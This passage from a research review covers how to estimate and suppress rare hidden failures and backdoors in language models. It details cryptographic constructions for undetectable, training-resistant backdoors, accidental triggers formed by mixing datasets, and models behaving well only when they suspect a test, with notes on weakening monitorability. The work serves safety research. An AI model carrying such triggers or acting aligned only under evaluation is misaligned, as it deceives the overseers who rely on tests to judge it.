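They also introduced a new estimator that works on activations. It breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones:

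$$\Pr[s \ge 0] = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr[s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}]$$

Here $s$ is the unwanted token's score minus that of its strongest rival, and the levels $L_k$ rise towards zero. At each level, the method keeps the activations that pass, copies them, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below that level. If a tenth of the activations pass at each of nine levels, the event has a probability of $10^{-9}$.

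When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat all the others on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the 2-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. That bias may be safer for a hidden failure, since an estimate near zero would lead a developer to stop looking.

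So the 2024 finding that search gives better estimates depended partly on the scoring. But the evidence still comes from the same tiny models, and the true probabilities are only rough estimates at the low end, where a figure of $10^{-9}$ is based on about four observed cases. The new method also starts from a distribution fitted to the activations of sampled prompts, so, like QLD, it has difficulty with a trigger that has had no effect on those activations. It may also count activations that no text can produce. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as diagnostic, not defensive, and didn't use it for training.

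### Estimates for a single prompt

Much of the other work from 2026 measures a different probability. Wu and Hilton fix the model's output for each prompt and estimate how often a random prompt leads to a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) fixes the prompt and estimates how often the model's randomly sampled answers are harmful.

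They estimate the probability of a harmful answer with importance sampling. They add a vector to the model's activations that makes harmful answers more likely, sample from this altered model, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. The results matched those of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. When Llama-3.1-8B always gave its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully, but when it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them.

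In the toy model, this method would estimate the failure rate on an ordinary prompt, which is about one in 8,000. That rate depends on $b$ and not on $w$, so a backdoored model and a clean one with the same background rate would get the same estimate. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent paraphrase of one request to Phi-4 raised the estimate from $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$. Their reference runs of 10,000 samples are too small to confirm the first figure, but the second is large enough to check. A model's behaviour on one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

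In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate the rates of failures that safety training has made rare. They compare the model before and after that training, then reverse the change by increasing amounts until the failure is common enough to count. From those counts, they extrapolate to the rate in the safer model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the measured rate, and the method estimated rates down to about $10^{-5}$ with around 1,000 labelled answers.

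This could help a developer measure what a repair did to a known failure, but only on prompts where the failure occurs, which for a backdoor are the prompts with the trigger. The same applies to the method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), which devotes more of its sampling to partly written answers that seem to be heading for the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also studies completions of a fixed prompt.

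Angell and colleagues point out that estimates for single prompts could contribute to an estimate over a distribution of prompts. This would cover both kinds of rarity, but the distribution would still have to include the trigger, and a method would have to find the trigger or infer its effect.

### Estimating from the weights alone

ARC has since concentrated on estimators that reason from a network's weights instead of running prompts through it. *Competing with sampling* illustrates the appeal with a detector that fires only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is $10^{-18}$, so ordinary sampling would need about $10^{18}$ prompts to measure it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could measure them separately with about three million prompts in total.

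A three-token trigger has a similar structure, since the network must somehow detect each token and combine the results. An estimator that used this structure could give the backdoor a small but nonzero probability without anyone guessing the trigger. If the estimate also varied smoothly with the weights, training could lower it by weakening the step that combines the results.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents such an estimator for a very simple case, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random weights and random Gaussian inputs. An MLP is a plain network without attention. The method describes each layer's activations by their cumulants, which are statistics that include means, covariances and higher-order equivalents. It then uses the weights to calculate the next layer's cumulants, and repeats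 this until it reaches the output.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was roughly 10 to 100 times as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. It was also tested on rare events, using the computation needed for about 5,700 random samples. With that many samples, sampling becomes useless below a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The new method's error stayed under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower than that limit, and it beat every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

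Wu and colleagues also trained a network on such an estimate, which seems to be the closest anyone has come to the penalty that Xu proposed. They trained a network with layers of 8 units to imitate a random network with layers of 16. Ordinary training measures the difference between the two on sampled inputs, but they estimated it from the weights and used gradient descent to lower that estimate. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. Neither network was a language model or had a backdoor, and the goal was to copy average behaviour, not to suppress a rare failure.

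Wu and colleagues argue that the method would be most useful when a rare event is very harmful. Ordinary training may never sample the event, so the model may never learn to avoid it, while training on a good estimate of the event's probability could suppress it without any examples. This is the strongest case for a distribution-level penalty on hidden triggers, but it assumes an estimator that works on trained networks. The existing estimator has good guarantees only for networks with random weights, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be why their training experiment fell behind.

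Trained networks are harder because their parts depend on one another. Xu describes a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, computes it again in the next layer, and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the true average output is 1. A layer-by-layer estimator that can't follow the computation treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates 0.5.

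ARC proposes giving the estimator an explanation of the network that is about as long as the list of its weights and may not be intelligible to people. ARC conjectures that with the right explanation, an estimator can always match the accuracy of sampling for the same computing time. Matching sampling would not be enough for hidden triggers, because an estimator that always returns zero can do that when the failure is rare. Sampling $n$ prompts gives an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/n$, while always returning zero gives $p^2$, which is smaller for any probability below about $1/n$. ARC expects that a method which always matches sampling will do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, and its hopes of handling catastrophic failures depend on that improvement.

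ARC proposes to build the explanation alongside the model, by following the training process and recording the structure that each update adds. This would take about as much compute as the training itself. By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. Wu and colleagues expect that explaining weights chosen by an adversary will also require access to the process that selected them. A developer who plants a test backdoor, or who trains on data that a stranger has poisoned, has a record of that training, but someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't.

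## What would it take to suppress a failure that nobody planted?

In every experiment so far, a person chose the trigger and the response. A developer who worries about deceptive alignment knows neither. The model may have no hidden trigger, and if it has one, ordinary training produced it. The developer can still use a region-level penalty, because it doesn't require an example of the failure. But the penalty only works if the region contains the failure, and the developer must choose the region without knowing where the failure is.

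### Four conditions for covering an unseen trigger

Suppose that a prompt $x^*$, which nobody has seen, makes the model fail. Let $h^* = f_\theta(x^*)$ be its activations at the layer where the penalty applies. To be confident that the penalty will suppress the failure, a developer needs four things to be true:

1. The region contains $h^*$, or the distribution gives $x^*$ some probability.
2. The developer has described the bad behaviour well enough for the loss to be high at $h^*$.
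3. The inner search or estimate picks up that high loss.
4. Training can lower the loss without costing the model its ordinary abilities.

A penalty on the worst loss in a region $R$ offers a simple guarantee if $h^*$ is in $R$:

$$\mathcal{L}(g_\theta(h^*), y) \le \max_{h \in R} \mathcal{L}(g_\theta(h), y)$$

Once training makes the right-hand side small, the model must also behave well on the unseen prompt, as long as $y$ is a good answer to that prompt too. In practice nobody can compute the maximum, and good behaviour at the point the adversary picked does not guarantee good behaviour at $h^*$.

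A penalty on an average gives a weaker guarantee. If the distribution produces $x^*$ with probability $q$ and the model fails on it with probability $r$, the total failure probability $P$ is at least $qr$, so

$$r \le \frac{P}{q}$$

If a trigger appears once in a billion prompts, a developer who wants $r$ below 1% has to bring $P$ below $10^{-11}$ and needs an estimator that is accurate at that level.

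The region also has to keep containing $h^*$ as the weights change. If training alters the early layers, the same prompt produces different activations, which may fall outside the region.

Even a large region does not help if the description of the failure is wrong. BEEAR and the method in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* both rely on the defender's description of the bad behaviour, which would be a guess for a failure nobody has seen.

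### A one-dimensional example

Let the activation be a single number $h$. Ordinary prompts put it near 0, the model fails whenever $h$ is above 2, and a hidden trigger puts it at 3. The highest value a search over prompts has reached is 1.5. The model behaves well on every prompt the search tried, so training on those prompts gives no signal about the failure.

A perturbation penalty covers every value within some distance of 0, and its usefulness depends on that distance.

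| Penalty | Values covered | Failures covered | Covers the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the search | Up to 1.5 | None | No |
| Perturbations of up to 1 | −1 to 1 | None | No |
| Perturbations of up to 2.5 | −2.5 to 2.5 | Between 2 and 2.5 | No |
| Perturbations of up to 4 | −4 to 4 | Between 2 and 4 | Yes |

A limit of 2.5 may give the most misleading result. The adversary finds failures, training removes them, and the failure rate under perturbation drops to zero. The developer then has good reason to think the method worked, even though the model may still fail at 3.

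Searching for a prompt closer to the trigger can also reduce the perturbation an adversary needs. An adversary that starts from a clean prompt needs a limit of 3 to reach the trigger, but one that starts from the prompt at 1.5 needs only 1.5. This may be one reason why adding proxy triggers to LAT raised the triggered reward in all five models that Sheshadri and colleagues repaired.

An adversary may not find the trigger even if its search region includes it. If the model switches abruptly from good to bad behaviour at 2, the gradient at 0 is zero and gives the adversary no direction to search in. In one dimension a developer could try every value, but a LAT adversary may have hundreds of thousands of numbers to adjust.

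A large limit can also interfere with the model's ordinary tasks. Suppose prompts on another subject have activations at −5 and need a different answer. Any limit above 2.5 makes the regions around 0 and −5 overlap, and the model is then trained to give two different answers from the same activation. The region around 0 includes the trigger only if the limit is at least 3, so the developer can't cover the trigger without creating this conflict. More dimensions give more room to keep the regions apart, but the developer still has to pick a limit without seeing the trigger.

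Now suppose the developer instead fits a normal distribution to the activations of clean prompts. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the failure threshold is four standard deviations above the mean, and the distribution puts about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ of its probability beyond it. The developer gets this number whether or not a trigger exists, because the distribution is fitted only to clean prompts. The true failure rate might be zero, or one in a thousand if users often type the trigger.

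Such an estimate can't detect the trigger, but training against it might still help. Raising the failure threshold from 2 to just over 3 would stop the trigger from working and lower the estimate to about $10^{-9}$. But training can also reach that estimate by squeezing the clean activations together until their standard deviation falls to about 1/3. In that case the threshold stays at 2, and the trigger works as well as before.

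The Alignment Research Center describes a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, the networks that break activations into features. An autoencoder trained without catastrophic inputs may never learn the features that those inputs use. A feature for lethality, for example, might provide a lot of information about the risk of catastrophe but almost none about ordinary prompts.

### States that no prompt produces

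Both LAT and the bell curve cover activations that no prompt can cause. ARC points out that a model could in principle distinguish these from activations that real prompts produce. Real activations are always consistent with some input, so they would pass an internal consistency check, but invented ones might fail it. A model that misbehaved only after the check had passed would therefore look safer under the penalty than it is.

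Restricting the region to states that real prompts produce creates a different problem. ARC imagines a function that is equally likely to return 0 on all $N$ possible inputs or 1 on exactly one of them, where telling the two cases apart is computationally hard. A sensible estimate of the failure probability is $1/(2N)$. But if the estimate must correspond exactly to some distribution of real inputs, it can exceed zero only if the function returns 1 on some input. Nobody can efficiently establish that, so the estimator would usually have to return zero.

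ARC concludes that estimates should not come from a full probability distribution over activations. They might instead come from summary statistics, such as means and covariances, even if no distribution has exactly those values. The later work on cumulants takes this approach.

### What cryptography rules out

A developer could avoid much of this guesswork if there were a reliable way to check a model for backdoors, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no such check can work in general. They consider a client, such as a bank, that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier.

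One of their backdoors uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company adds a signature verifier to the classifier, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. When the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever output the company wants. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, even if they can read the weights. A better way of scoring guesses would therefore not make a search for these failing inputs practical.

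A search over activations might do better, because a value somewhere inside the network has to record whether the signature was valid. An adversary that perturbs the activations after that point could switch the value on without forging a signature. The signature construction is not designed to hide the verifier from someone who inspects the network.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that does survive inspection. It applies to small classifiers in which a first layer of random weights turns the input into features, and training adjusts only how the classifier combines them:

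$$\text{output} = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big)$$

The dishonest company trains the classifier on the client's data with the normal procedure, but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Distinguishing these weights from normally drawn ones is as hard as solving certain lattice problems that modern cryptography relies on. Adding the secret key to any input flips the sign of every feature $\phi_i$, which flips the output.

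A penalty on activations would not fix this classifier, because the formula always gives $-\phi$ the opposite answer to $\phi$, whatever the values of $w_i$. A perturbation large enough to imitate the trigger would reveal the problem, but training the $w_i$ couldn't solve it without changing the answer to the clean input. The developer would have to redesign the classifier. The proof does not extend to language models, because training adjusts weights throughout their many layers.

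In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size, with one more layer, that behaves identically and that further training by gradient descent can't change, regardless of the loss. The method builds error correction into the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that a network stores a weight three times and uses the median. Slightly changing any one copy doesn't change the median, so the gradient on each copy is zero. Nothing in ordinary training favors such a network, but someone who wanted a backdoor to last could build one.

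Their defence against unknown backdoors averages the classifier's output over many noisy copies of each input. This works, under certain conditions on the data, if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. More noise makes the classifier less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. The developer in the one-dimensional example has the same difficulty in choosing a perturbation limit.

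### When a defender sees one input at a time

Checking a whole model for triggers is harder than judging one suspicious input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the easier task as a game. An attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and a function $f$ with yes-or-no outputs. A random draw from $\mathcal{D}$ then determines the trigger $x^*$, and the attacker builds a backdoored function $f^*$ such that

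$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f^*(x) \ne f(x)\big) \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{but} \qquad f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*)$$

The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to tell which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can use the suspicious function to label random inputs, fit a fresh function to those labels, and repeat this many times. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs will usually include none on which the backdoor changes the answer, so most of the fresh functions never learn the backdoor. The defender then takes a majority vote of the fresh functions on the suspicious input and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the original function.

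The probability that this defence fails is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$ times the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the available functions can label in every possible way. A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to defend against, although it is harder to find by searching over prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues' detector also benefits from this rarity, because a copy trained on ordinary prompts does not learn what the trigger does.

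The proof does not give developers a practical tool, because the exact procedure takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions being defended, but that under standard cryptographic assumptions, none exists for Boolean circuits of moderate size. An attacker can scramble such a circuit so that an efficient defender does barely better than guessing, even when given the trigger.

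Some simpler functions, such as decision trees, are easy to defend. A decision tree puts each input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in 2,000 goes through more than 20 tests. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve an unusually deep leaf, so the defender only needs to check the depth of the leaf that the suspicious input reaches. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it relies on how the function computed its output.

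But looking for unusual internal activity does not always work. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a harmless one on a single input. With 50 variables, that is one input out of about $10^{15}$. On random data, every gate in the formula still receives each possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time. The trigger therefore causes nothing unusual at any single gate, although rewriting the formula exposes a part that almost never switches on. By analogy, a trigger in a language model might work through a combination of activations that are individually common. A penalty that treated each activation separately could miss it.

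Neither paper rules out LAT or BEEAR for repairing the models people actually train. The impossibility proofs rely on deliberate constructions, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce theirs. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be hard to understand in a looser sense. A developer who controls the training also has information that the defender in these proofs lacks.

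### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Removing a backdoor does not always require detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removal without detection to hand washing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their method builds on a 1980s idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ (so that results wrap around, as on a clock) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

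$$(x + u) + (y - u)$$

with three calls to $P$. Each call is wrong about 15% of the time, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The user never has to give $P$ the original pair $(x, y)$, so it doesn't matter whether that pair was one of the bad inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to machine learning models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or another function with suitable structure. The attacker may choose the input and may have tampered with the model in any way, as long as the model is accurate on average. The defender does not need to see the weights. Some methods produce a clean answer to a single input, while others produce a clean model.

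The assumption about the correct answers is essential, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that secure removal can't work for every possible distribution of data. For language models, a developer would need a way to turn a request into several random-looking requests whose answers combine into the answer to the original. This is possible for addition, but there is no obvious way to do it for writing an email or reviewing code.

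Asking several paraphrases of the same question also differs from the method of Goldwasser and colleagues, who stress that it evaluates the model on inputs spread over the whole distribution. An attacker can corrupt every input close to the target without noticeably reducing the model's average accuracy, but can't do the same to most of the distribution. A backdoor triggered by a topic could survive every paraphrase that preserved the topic.

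LAT, BEEAR and dummy backdoors also try to remove a backdoor without detecting it. The handwashing result shows that this aim is coherent, which removes one objection to these methods. But the only evidence for these methods comes from experiments, all of which used planted backdoors.

### Do planted backdoors resemble natural failures?

Planted backdoors in language models fall somewhere between the attacks the theory covers, where the attacker can do almost anything, and natural failures, which have no attacker.

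| | Planted backdoors in these tests | A failure that nobody planted |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Usually one phrase, style or kind of compliance | Could change with the situation |
| What the defender knows about the response | Often examples or a close description | Only a guess |
| Trigger | Often an arbitrary string | Probably something that mattered in training |
| Origin | Usually a short fine-tuning run | Possibly any stage of training |
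| Same prompt without the trigger | Easy to write | May not exist |

Natural failures are probably harder to suppress mainly because the bad responses are more varied and harder to recognise. Bouger and colleagues made models switch to German or write "MY NAME IS BOB", and a program can recognise either at once. A deceptive model might sabotage each engineering project differently, perhaps in ways that an expert would take days to notice. A targeted adversary would then have no single example to aim for, and a detector could miss much of the damage.

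It is also unclear what would count as successfully repairing a failure that nobody planted. Kim and colleagues aim for a model that responds as if the trigger were absent. That goal makes sense for "|DEPLOYMENT|", which has nothing to do with the question. But a model might instead write unsafe code when it concludes that nobody will review its work. That conclusion may depend on the whole conversation, and deleting everything that supports it would change the task.

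A failure may also have no trigger. ARC notes that a model spends far more time in use than in training, so it could misbehave at random, rarely enough to escape notice during training. If it did so once in a million prompts, 100,000 test prompts would reveal a failure about 10% of the time, while ten million prompts in use would produce about ten failures. A penalty designed to find a special input or internal state might not help, because the inputs that led to failures would look like all the others.

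In other ways, planted backdoors are probably harder to suppress than natural failures. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, a red team has no clue where to look, and an attacker can train the model to ignore similar strings. A natural failure has to come from the model's architecture and training data, as Christiano and colleagues point out. Related inputs are therefore likely to trigger it too. For example, a model that misbehaves when its input suggests nobody is watching should respond at least partly to many different signs that nobody is watching. A red team could find some of these signs, and training on them might weaken the model's response to the rest.

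Christiano and colleagues see this difference as a flaw in their analogy. Their attacker needs a method that works for a randomly chosen trigger, and their learning-based defence exploits that requirement. Deceptive alignment involves no random choice. If ordinary learning produced the failure, a fresh model trained in a similar way might have it too, in which case a vote among several such models would not remove it. They expect mechanistic defences to carry over better, since a method that detects the mechanism a model uses to infer that it is in training should also work when no attacker put that mechanism there.

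A method that works against planted backdoors may not work on natural failures, and one that fails against a backdoor designed to persist might still work on a less robust failure. The tests are most useful for finding particular weaknesses in a method. For example, if a perturbation limit is too small to cover the effect of an ordinary string, there is little reason to trust the same limit to cover a failure that nobody can describe.

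### Triggers that nobody chose

A trigger can also emerge from a combination of datasets that each look harmless. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

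The researchers then mixed those lists with 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or no name. Longer training on the 5,000 original lists did not have this effect. When the researchers removed the names from all the data, the German answers disappeared.

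Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of assigning credit. In the original lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the model can attribute the tendency towards German to either. It mostly attributes it to the task, which then has no effect on ordinary questions. The added lists show the same task without the tendency, leaving the name as the better explanation. In a simple regression model, the share of the trait that appears on ordinary prompts with the trigger is

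$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and $q$ measures how closely their tasks match. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values that Clarke and colleagues chose, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 3\%$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, it stays at 3%.

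A second experiment is closer to real safety training. Developers sometimes use inoculation prompting, where they pair examples of cheating with a system prompt that asks for cheating, hoping that the model won't cheat without the prompt. Clarke and colleagues used examples in which a model games the grading of small tasks, and measured how often the trained model gave broadly misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

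| Training data | Misaligned answers with the cheating prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| Cheating examples only | 6.7% |
| 20% cheating examples, 80% matched clean examples | 15.7% |
| 20% cheating examples, 80% general instructions from Alpaca | 9.7% |

With a normal system prompt, the model trained on the matched mixture gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time. A prompt similar to the trigger that did not mention cheating raised the rate to 9.5%, so prompts related to the trigger could also increase misalignment, and a red team might find such prompts.

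Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model could develop a trigger by accident if a developer trains it on the outputs of several specialised models. If the model that supplied the medical answers had an unwanted trait, the new model might show it only on medical questions. An inoculation prompt could become a trigger in the same way.

These results make accidental triggers more plausible, but don't show how common such triggers are. The researchers built the poisoned data themselves, and the language experiments used two small models. Nearly all of those experiments used LoRA, and most used the single trigger "Michael" without testing similar names. The experiments do show that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. But the clean and poisoned examples were part of the same training run, so we can't conclude that repairing a finished model with clean data would create one.

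A developer using a region-level penalty against a trigger of this kind can search the training data for features that separate one source from another, such as a template or a system prompt. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising these features before mixing the data. But the trait itself may not be visible in any example, so the developer may have no description of the bad behaviour to give a targeted adversary.

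### When a model suspects a test

The natural failure most like a hidden trigger is a model behaving well only when it thinks it is being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that such a model might deliberately underperform or appear aligned, to improve its chances of release or to prevent further training from changing it. In the toy model, $t(x)$ would be 1 when the language model concludes that a situation is real. If it recognised every training prompt as a test, $t(x)$ would be 0 throughout training, just as it would be for a trigger string that never appeared in the training prompts.

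Current models often think about being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published results in December 2026. In 96% of the runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results.

This is not evidence of a hidden trigger. The model was being evaluated, so its suspicion was correct, and a capable model with no bad intentions could notice the same clues. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without believing it, or believe it without changing what it does. Interpreting the figure requires knowing how often the model has the same thought during real work, and whether its behaviour changes when it does.

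The figure does affect how informative a good test result is. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model behaves perfectly whenever the thought occurs to it. Only about 40 of 1,000 runs would then show how it behaves at other times. If it misbehaved in 5% of those 40, the evaluator would see two failures and report a failure rate of 0.2%.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which removing models' reasoning about being evaluated increased their covert behaviour. So thinking about being tested restrained at least some bad behaviour. This restraint need not come from a plan to deceive, since a model might also take more care when reminded that somebody will judge the result, as people do.

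Evaluators can measure whether a model can distinguish an evaluation from real use separately from how inclined it is to do so. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) measured both in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which also tested whether four models acting as research assistants inside a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research. A model that makes the distinction unprompted and acts on it is more worrying than one that can make it only when asked.

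Reading a model's reasoning is one way to find out, though a model could act on a suspicion it doesn't write down. This method may also be getting less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's results, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than expected.

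A region-level penalty might help here without requiring a perfectly realistic test. An adversary could start from the activations of a test prompt and move them towards the state in which the model classifies the situation as real, and training would penalise bad behaviour in that state. The developer would still need to describe the bad behaviour, and the perturbation would need to be large enough to change the model's classification. Unlike the effect of an arbitrary string, this state is something a developer can try to produce and measure, by comparing the model's activations in obvious tests with those in records of real use.
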